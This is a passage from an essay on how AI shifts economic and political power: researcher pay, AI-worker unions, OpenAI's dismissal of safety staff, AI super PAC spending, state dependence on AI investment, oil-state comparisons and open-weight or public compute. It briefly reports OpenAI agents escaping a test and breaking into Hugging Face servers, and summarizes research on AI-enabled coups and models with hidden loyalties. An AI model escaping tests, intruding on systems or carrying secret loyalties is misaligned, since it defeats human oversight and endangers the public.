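where C is what the company spends on compute, g is the improvement with her, and g₀ is the improvement it would get from its best alternative. If she makes $10 billion of compute 1 percent more productive and nobody else could, she is worth $100 million. Without the compute, the same insight would earn her much less. Zuckerberg said that recruits wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible.

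High pay doesn't necessarily give researchers much say over what their company does. Much of that pay is stock they receive only if they stay, so leaving over a disagreement can be extremely expensive. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* adds that people who resign lose their bargaining power. Strikers keep their jobs if they win, and can threaten to strike again.

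Some Google DeepMind employees in Britain are trying to organize instead. On November 12, 2026, two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said management had refused to negotiate seriously. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Google has also agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new workplace access law (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

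The vote is expected to cover 1,000 to 1,200 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organizers want a right to refuse projects for ethical reasons, especially military projects that automate killing. Winning the vote might not secure this right, because British law on compulsory recognition has traditionally required employers to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. In that case, the organizers would have to use workers' leverage to win it.

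### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

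OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't publish the details.

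The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the scope of their jobs. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

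Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the company within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. The three also mentioned rumors about a shared board-level memo. They said they had had no chance to respond because OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

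Korbak said a guard took his badge and walked him out. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI had good grounds. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss a safety researcher who mishandles secrets and also find her criticism inconvenient. Either way, the researchers couldn't continue most of this work without OpenAI's models and internal records.

Wang urged the remaining employees to take a stand. They have shown they can act across companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

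The statement let each signer see how many others shared their concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish that kind of common knowledge. Workers considering a strike need it too, because each has to judge whether enough others will join. But the statement was far from a strike, since the signers didn't threaten to stop working and included senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist.

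### When AI does more of the research

*Pacing the Frontier* says that leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. In the formula for a researcher's value, automation would raise g₀, the improvement the company can get without her. If AI alone could make the $10 billion of compute 0.9 percent more productive, a researcher who could make it 1 percent more productive would be worth $10 million, a tenth of her earlier value.

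Her value might rise for a while first. If AI does most of the experiments but still needs someone to choose among them, companies will spend more on compute and each good choice will matter more. With $100 billion of compute, the same advantage of 0.1 percentage points would be worth $100 million again. This favors a few people with unusually good judgment, and only while their judgment remains better than the AI's.

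Automating AI research could also weaken a walkout. If OpenAI's staff had left in 2023, the company would have kept its chips and models but had almost nobody who could improve them. A company with thousands of AI systems doing research could keep making progress without its human staff, though perhaps more slowly and with less oversight. Researchers who worry about safety might hesitate to strike because of that reduced oversight.

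Workers might also worry that a strike would help a less careful competitor. A strike at one company gives them leverage over management because the company falls behind rivals that keep working. But workers who joined the company because they trusted it more than its rivals may not want that to happen.

### Where leverage could last

Augmented workers have the best chance of keeping leverage where a few of them do work that AI can't do alone and that others can't quickly learn. Samsung's memory workers and the dockworkers were in this position without augmentation. An augmented technician who could repair the machines in an advanced chip factory might have even more power, since a long shutdown would affect AI companies around the world.

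Working near a valuable asset doesn't by itself give workers leverage. In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards who protect the California offices of AI and technology companies authorized a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). If they struck, the contractors that employ them could send other guards, and the companies' models would keep running in data centers elsewhere.

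Governments often step in when a stoppage would do too much damage. In 2022, Congress imposed a contract on US railroad workers after members of four of their twelve unions rejected it. 권 reports that South Korea's labor ministry has since said that bonuses tied to a fixed percentage of profit can't be the subject of a labor dispute. This could make it harder for Samsung's workers to repeat their success. Workers who can halt a vital service or industry may therefore need political support as well as bargaining power.

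Laws that require a person to do or approve certain work could preserve workers' leverage after AI is technically able to replace them. US airlines must have two pilots in the cockpit, however capable the autopilot is. If every bridge design needs an engineer's signature, engineers can stop construction by refusing to sign. But if AI lets each engineer check ten times as many designs, a tenth of the engineers can keep construction going. Legislators can also remove these requirements. In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets AI renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

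A union that covered several companies would make substitutes harder to find. *Unions for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes organizing AI workers across companies and countries so that they could strike at several companies at once. Workers would then have less fear that striking would help a rival company. Hollywood writers, who struck against all the major studios together, offer a working model. A union of augmented workers could also demand that suppliers keep its members' neural links running during a dispute.

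A strike by augmented workers would face serious legal obstacles in the United States. Federal law generally forbids unions from pressuring a neutral company in order to influence another employer, so workers at a bank might not be able to picket the company that supplies its AI. The law may also not protect researchers who supervise other people. Strikes are also limited by geography, since one in California wouldn't stop work at a lab in China.

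Employers might accept such a union more readily than they expect. Wright argues that rising worker power hurts owners at first but can help them beyond some point, partly because workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. The dockworkers' contract partly fits this argument, since it bans full automation but allows some new equipment if the ports hire people to work with it. However, Wright's argument is theoretical and rests on the assumption that owners still need workers' cooperation.

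Workers who expect their leverage to fade have good reason to bargain for something that lasts. The Samsung deal pays the memory workers' special bonus in company stock, though it may still need shareholders' approval. The workers could then still own part of the company if AI one day runs the factory without them.

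## How AI capital becomes political power

Owners of AI can influence a government by paying for campaigns and lobbyists, by investing so much that officials fear losing the investment, and by selling services that the government comes to need. Their campaign spending gained them little in the 2026 US midterm elections.

### Campaign money

American super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

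Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections.

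The table uses figures from Sataua and, for Colorado, from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | What the AI super PACs spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First about $15 million for Alex Bores, Leading the Future over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Pro-industry groups $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
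| Florida 25th District | Public First $857,000 for Scott Singer, Leading the Future $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent attacked her over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline".

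These losses don't prove that the money had no effect. Committees spend most where they expect a close race, so some of their candidates would have lost by more without it. But the industry seems to have lost confidence in this spending. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the industry's super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, and that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

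Super PACs can still advertise impressive records. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network that AI donors copied, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. It won all 74 races where it backed the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

A super PAC can also influence politicians without spending anything. A senator may vote against regulation if she expects that supporting it would bring $10 million of hostile advertising. The threat works only while politicians fear it, so after a few expensive defeats, an industry can lose influence that matters much more than the money it wasted. White thinks that Fairshake's defeats have already weakened its influence over Congress.

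### Lobbying

Lobbyists try to influence politicians who have already been elected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

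These sums are tiny next to what the industry spends on data centers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that Amazon, Google's parent, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest more than $800 billion in capital in 2026. At that rate, the five companies would invest as much every 52 minutes as the super PACs spent on the midterms ($79 million). The super PACs' main donors are mostly other people and companies, but the industry could clearly afford to spend far more on politics than it has so far.

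Spending more on lobbying might not help. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money didn't reliably win. On most of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years, because blocking a proposal is much easier than passing one. This helps AI companies that want to avoid federal regulation more than those that want Congress to override state laws, which requires passing a bill.

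Being known as a campaign donor helps people get meetings with senior officials. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), an activist group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described the members as campaign donors and not just as constituents.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, but do much worse once voters pay attention. AI data centers now get plenty of attention, and Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. Military contracts get much less attention. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

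### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known evidence that American policy follows the preferences of the rich is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favored a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people at middle incomes and at the 90th percentile, recorded which interest groups took a side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

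The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people favored, and about 45 percent of those that four fifths favored. Interest groups also had a substantial effect, and business groups had a larger one than mass-membership groups. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

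Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of the middle class and of the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time (about 98 questions) and the middle class 47 percent (about 87), a gap that chance could easily produce.

These results are compatible, because when two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell which of them the government is responding to. Gilens and Page suggest that ordinary people often get what they want because the affluent want it too. That would serve ordinary people well until their interests diverged from those of the affluent, as they might over how to tax AI.

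Neither study offers much evidence about people who own AI companies. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which two schoolteachers late in their careers might earn together. An implant that raised a worker's pay could move her household into the top tenth, but that group can't grow beyond a tenth of households. The data also end eight years before court decisions allowed super PACs.

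### Governments that need the investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses have a privileged position in politics even if they never lobby. Voters blame governments for unemployment, but in a market economy companies decide whether to build factories and hire people. Officials can't order companies to invest, so they have to offer inducements and avoid policies that might discourage investment.

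The AI boom seems to strongly support Lindblom's argument. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts investment in data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroads took. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, writes that the Trump administration has staked its economic platform on the industry.

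But Furman finds that the US economy depends on this investment much less than its size suggests. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment. With the stock market boom included, the gain is about 0.6 percent and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. In the model, ending both booms would cut growth by half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, without causing a recession. Furman stresses that these results come from one model and are not definitive.

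The Bank of England is more worried about how companies are paying for the boom. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others. Chipmakers, data center operators and the largest cloud companies are together borrowing more than the British government. The cloud companies alone will issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, and their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

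This gives AI companies a kind of leverage that Lindblom didn't emphasize. A finance minister might postpone a tax on AI profits because she fears announcing it would set off a crash, even if the data centers employ few of her voters. High public debt adds to this leverage because it leaves governments less able to respond to a crisis. The Bank also says that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates, which makes that debt more expensive.

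Lindblom's critics point out that governments can tax capital without driving it away. Przeworski and Wallerstein showed in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) that a tax on profits needn't discourage investment if companies can deduct what they invest. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips that bring in $120, and the tax rate is 40 percent. The deduction saves it $40 in tax, so the chips cost it $60. It keeps $72 of the $120, which is a 20 percent return, the same as it would earn without the tax.

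US law already lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment at once. A higher tax on AI profits might therefore reduce investment less than the industry warns. But Przeworski and Wallerstein found that companies adjust their investment if they expect the tax to change. A company that can build in several countries will also prefer the one that lets it keep more of the profit.

Governments also gain leverage over a company once its data center is built. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A mining company can demand generous terms before it digs, but it can't move the mine afterward, so the government can then raise taxes. This is the hold-up problem with the state in the owner's place. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, including $27 billion, or two thirds, for computing equipment.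 The company has to replace this equipment every few years to stay competitive, so a government that pushed too hard could be left with the building and the power lines but no new chips.

### Governments that need the service

The US Defense Department has tested how far a state can defy an AI supplier. In July 2025 it hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it use AI in national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's models were the first on the military's classified networks.

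During its dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This bars the military, and contractors doing work for it, from using Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. In August 2026 a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

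This caused problems for the government. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the military had found an adequate replacement for Claude, which it had reportedly struggled to remove from critical systems. But the government had other suppliers, and it has since made deals with some of them that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

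Having several suppliers made the government's position much stronger. Under the Shapley value, a buyer that needs one of n interchangeable suppliers to produce something worth 100 can expect to receive 100 × n/(n + 1). That is 80 with four suppliers, and losing one reduces it only to 75. With a single supplier it is 50. If all four companies had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the military might have had to accept them.

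SpaceX has shown what can happen when a government has only one supplier. In June 2025, after President Trump suggested canceling Musk's government contracts, Musk said that SpaceX would decommission its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and SpaceX kept its contracts.

In each of these disputes, executives and officials settled the terms, and ordinary citizens had no direct part. Anthropic's limits might have protected citizens from surveillance, and some will be glad that a company was strong enough to refuse. Others will object that a private company shouldn't decide what an elected government's army may do.

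### Whether rulers still need citizens

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that Europeans gained many of their rights by bargaining with rulers who needed soldiers and taxes to fight wars. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Most Swedish men had the vote within a decade.

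Governments now have a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers produce more and pay more tax. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that this reason would disappear if AI could do people's work and most income came from data centers. Governments could then neglect their people without wishing them harm. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue neglect their people.

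*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond government. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. AI could gradually remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to change the laws that protect workers.

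Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared their leader, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. Senior civil servants wouldn't carry out his orders, workers across the country went on strike, and Kapp gave up within five days.

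If a coup needs n people, and each independently refuses with probability q, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is less than 1 percent. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only five people, that chance would be 95 percent. Real soldiers don't decide independently. They watch one another and often join whichever side seems likely to win, so large conspiracies sometimes succeed. But a plot that needs only five people still has far fewer points at which it can fail.

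Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that openly obey one leader or have secret loyalties built in during training, and about a small group having sole access to the most powerful models. They propose training AI to refuse illegal orders, letting outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities. If this worked, AI could be a better safeguard than soldiers because nobody could bribe or frighten it, but it would be a worse one if whoever controlled the training could quietly remove the refusals.

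No government can yet run an army or a tax office without people, so all three arguments are forecasts. The coup argument requires the least change, because AI could take over enough military and official work to make a coup possible while most citizens still had jobs and paid taxes.

### The comparison with oil states

Researchers dispute whether oil revenue makes governments less accountable. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that the ones that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say; it pays for police and soldiers; and it can make a country rich without moving people into the kinds of jobs that tend to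 produce independent organizations.

Haber and Menaldo objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many oil-producing dictatorships were already dictatorships before they found oil.

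Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's harm to democracy appears mainly after about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and took much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the oil and began to collect the money. If this explanation is right, a resource's effect on democracy depends on who owns it, and AI might weaken democracy most where the state receives the income from it.

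The United States is far from that point. In fiscal year 2024, the federal government got about 49 percent of its revenue from personal income taxes, 35 percent from payroll taxes and only 11 percent from corporate income taxes. It would face a serious revenue shortfall if Americans stopped earning wages.

This could change as AI grows. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and each makes up half of all income. Workers then provide two thirds of its revenue. If labor's share of income falls to 26 percent, as in the earlier example where capital grows sixteenfold, workers provide 41 percent. If it falls to 1 percent, they provide 2 percent. In the 26 percent case, workers pay nearly four times as much tax as before because they earn more, but total revenue grows sixfold, so the government depends less on their taxes.

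Oil is also an imperfect guide in other ways. An oil ministry can pay police officers but can't replace them, while AI might do some of their work. But oil states can sell nearly all their output abroad, whereas AI companies still sell much of theirs to domestic customers, who need incomes to pay for it. Norway, the usual hopeful example, was an established democracy when oil companies found its largest early field in 1969. It remains one, with much of the revenue in a public fund. This fits Haber and Menaldo's view that what a country was like before oil matters a great deal, and suggests that democracies should decide how to share AI income before it becomes large.

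### What a state can do to an owner

Property rights depend on laws that a state makes and enforces. In November 2020, Chinese regulators suspended the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized the regulators in a speech the previous month, and he later gave up control of the company.

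Democracies have broken up very large companies. The US Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, and the telephone monopoly AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984. John D. Rockefeller became even richer after 1911, because his shares in the separate companies rose in value. A breakup can therefore reduce owners' control over a market without reducing their wealth, which they can still spend on politics.

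Courts also limit what governments can do. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. In September 2025, a federal judge who had ruled that Google had illegally monopolized search declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google.

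A government could easily seize a data center, because data centers can't move and need a great deal of electricity. Running it would be harder, because the government would need the company's engineers, or other people who knew how to maintain the models, and a steady supply of new chips. A small country whose citizens rely on data centers abroad has none to seize.

Votes give citizens some control over these powers, and each vote counts the same however clever or rich the voter is. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson both lost their races in November, and that Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas. But voters don't always use this power against owners. A proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the election.

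A state strong enough to control AI owners could also use their AI against its citizens. Breaking up a company or taking over its data centers reduces the owners' power, but citizens gain only if they can still remove the people who run the state.

### Where augmented citizens would make a difference

Augmentation could help people monitor their government. According to POGO, members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. Few voters could read them all, but a voter with an AI could find out in minutes what each would do and how her representative voted. She can already do that on a phone, so a neural link would add little. The companies' lobbyists also use AI, and they have more of it than voters do.

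Augmentation could matter more to public finances. If augmented people did valuable work that AI couldn't do alone, the government would still need their taxes and would have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If they earned most of their money by directing a rented AI that worked nearly as well without them, the government could tax the AI's owner instead.

Neural links might even help people plotting a coup. An officer who thinks with an AI could lose access to it as soon as she disobeyed. If the links also recorded how officers reacted to orders, a commander who could see the data might work out who was likely to refuse and leave them out of the plan.

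Links between augmented minds could help citizens resist, if the citizens controlled them, by letting them organize quickly and in private. In 1920, Germans without any augmentation defeated Kapp's coup by going on strike, because the trains, the post and the ministries couldn't run without them. If AI ran all of these, a strike might have little effect on the government, even if millions of augmented people could agree to it within seconds.

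## Ways to give many people a claim on the assets

A neural link gives its user an implant, which she may not own, and access to AI that other people own. Other measures could give her a copy of the AI, time on public chips, or a share of AI companies' profits.

| Measure | What a person holds | Who could take it away | Who pays | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural link to a rented AI | An implant and an account | The implant maker or the AI company | Investors, for now | Only in trials |
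| Open-weight model on her own computer | A permanent copy and the machine | Nobody can do it remotely | She does | Yes |
| Public compute | Temporary use of public chips | The agency in charge | Taxpayers | Yes, mainly for researchers and startups |
| Universal basic compute | A regular allowance of AI use | The legislature or the data center's owner | Taxpayers or AI companies | Only as a proposal |
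| Public wealth fund | A yearly payment | The legislature | Shareholders, if companies hand over stock | For oil, but not for AI |
| Profit-sharing pledge | A possible benefit from future donations | The company, unless the pledge binds it | Shareholders | Only as a proposal |

### A model on one's own computer

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability and looked for the first publicly available closed model that had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

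Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how useful it will be at work.

Few people could run the largest of these models at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At half a byte each, the parameters would nearly fill the memory of five Nvidia B300 chips, leaving little room for the user's own work. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, a server with eight of them would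 cost about $58 an hour to rent, or about $500,000 a year.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model scored 3 points below the best closed one on another widely used index, while the best model that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top. Running AI on a single GPU therefore sacrifices far more capability than choosing an open model. Epoch AI was more optimistic in August 2025, when it found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

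People could also share a bigger machine. If 200 people split the cost of those eight B300s, each would pay about $2,500 a year. They could form a cooperative where each member has one vote for the board, like the ones that brought electricity to much of rural America in the 1930s. But they would have to buy the chips, because a cloud company could cut them off if they rented.

### Whether companies will keep releasing models

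A company can't take back a model that people have downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, users would have to fall back on models like Ergo, about three months further behind.

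American companies accuse these developers of relying on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that methods of using American models' output were becoming more sophisticated. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

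The US government has debated banning Chinese open-weight models but has not done so. By mid-October, it hadn't put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic has made distillation harder, partly by preventing customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. To limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers, a US rule has also required licenses since November 19.

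These measures seem to be slowing releases. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because of better defenses against distillation. They also said Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. A user who kept a model like that for six months would be about eight months behind by the end, or about 14 months behind if she had to wait a year for the next one. So someone who runs a Chinese model at home to avoid depending on American companies still depends on them indirectly, because the next version may require American chips and perhaps answers from American models.

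### Misuse and lost investment

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A British government institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry reached a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

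Defenders can use the closed models during that time to find and fix security flaws. This works less well against biological weapons, which Amodei thinks may soon become a serious AI risk, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software. Developers could hold back the weights of models with especially dangerous abilities and release the rest, since an implant user who wants help with email doesn't need a model with expert knowledge of virology. But if dangerous abilities keep improving along with general ones, this policy could permanently keep the models people can own behind the closed ones.

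Open weights could also discourage investment, because a company that spends billions on a model may have only a few months to earn the money back before a free rival appears. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Customers have evidently paid a great deal for a lead of a few months, although they may pay less as open models improve.

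### Public compute

The US National AI Research Resource has run as a pilot since January 2024. It gives American researchers and educators access to government supercomputers and to services donated by companies. The task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the pilot has received. By Furman's estimate, companies now invest $2.6 billion in data centers every 27 hours.

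California is less far along. A 2025 law created a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute and report by January 2027, but made even the planning depend on money from a later budget. The European Union already offers startups and small companies free time on public supercomputers. It also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By the more pessimistic estimate of how much compute an all-day assistant takes, 500,000 of these chips could provide one to only about 40 million people, or 9 percent of the EU's population, even if each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s.

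In programs like these, officials decide who gets computing time, and access usually ends when the project does. But researchers at Swiss universities trained the Apertus model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, so users could keep it even if the government ended the program.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, cite Apertus as a model for a "public option", an AI that governments would run in competition with private companies. They admit that Apertus can't match the leading models. A good enough public option would still help people who never used it, because their AI providers would have to compete with it.

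### A compute allowance

In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested that "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate.

The right to sell would help people who need money more than AI, but it could also return the compute to large owners. An equal share of the tokens in Epoch AI's Kimi K2.6 estimate would be worth about 75 cents a day at Kimi's prices. Someone living on $3 a day would have good reason to sell. When Russia's government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many people sold theirs for cash, and managers and financiers built up controlling stakes.

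A government could let people sell each month's compute allowance but not the right to future ones. A woman who needed rent money in March could sell that month's compute and still have April's. AI companies might still end up using most of the compute, but they would have to keep paying for it. She would still depend on whoever ran the data center, unless the law gave her an enforceable claim on a particular amount of its capacity.

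### Alaska's dividend

Alaska shows how a public fund can pay people without giving them control. Its constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend from the fund to nearly every resident.

In 2016 Alaska's usual formula would have paid a dividend of about $2,050 a person, but the governor vetoed half of the money, so residents got $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto, ruling that the constitution protects the fund's principal but the dividend depends on the normal budget process. In 2025 each resident received $1,000 from a fund that held more than $100,000 per resident.

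The dividend gives Alaskans no say in where oil companies drill. A resident who opposes a new oil field gets the same check as one who works there. Both can vote for legislators who regulate drilling, but they could do that without the fund.

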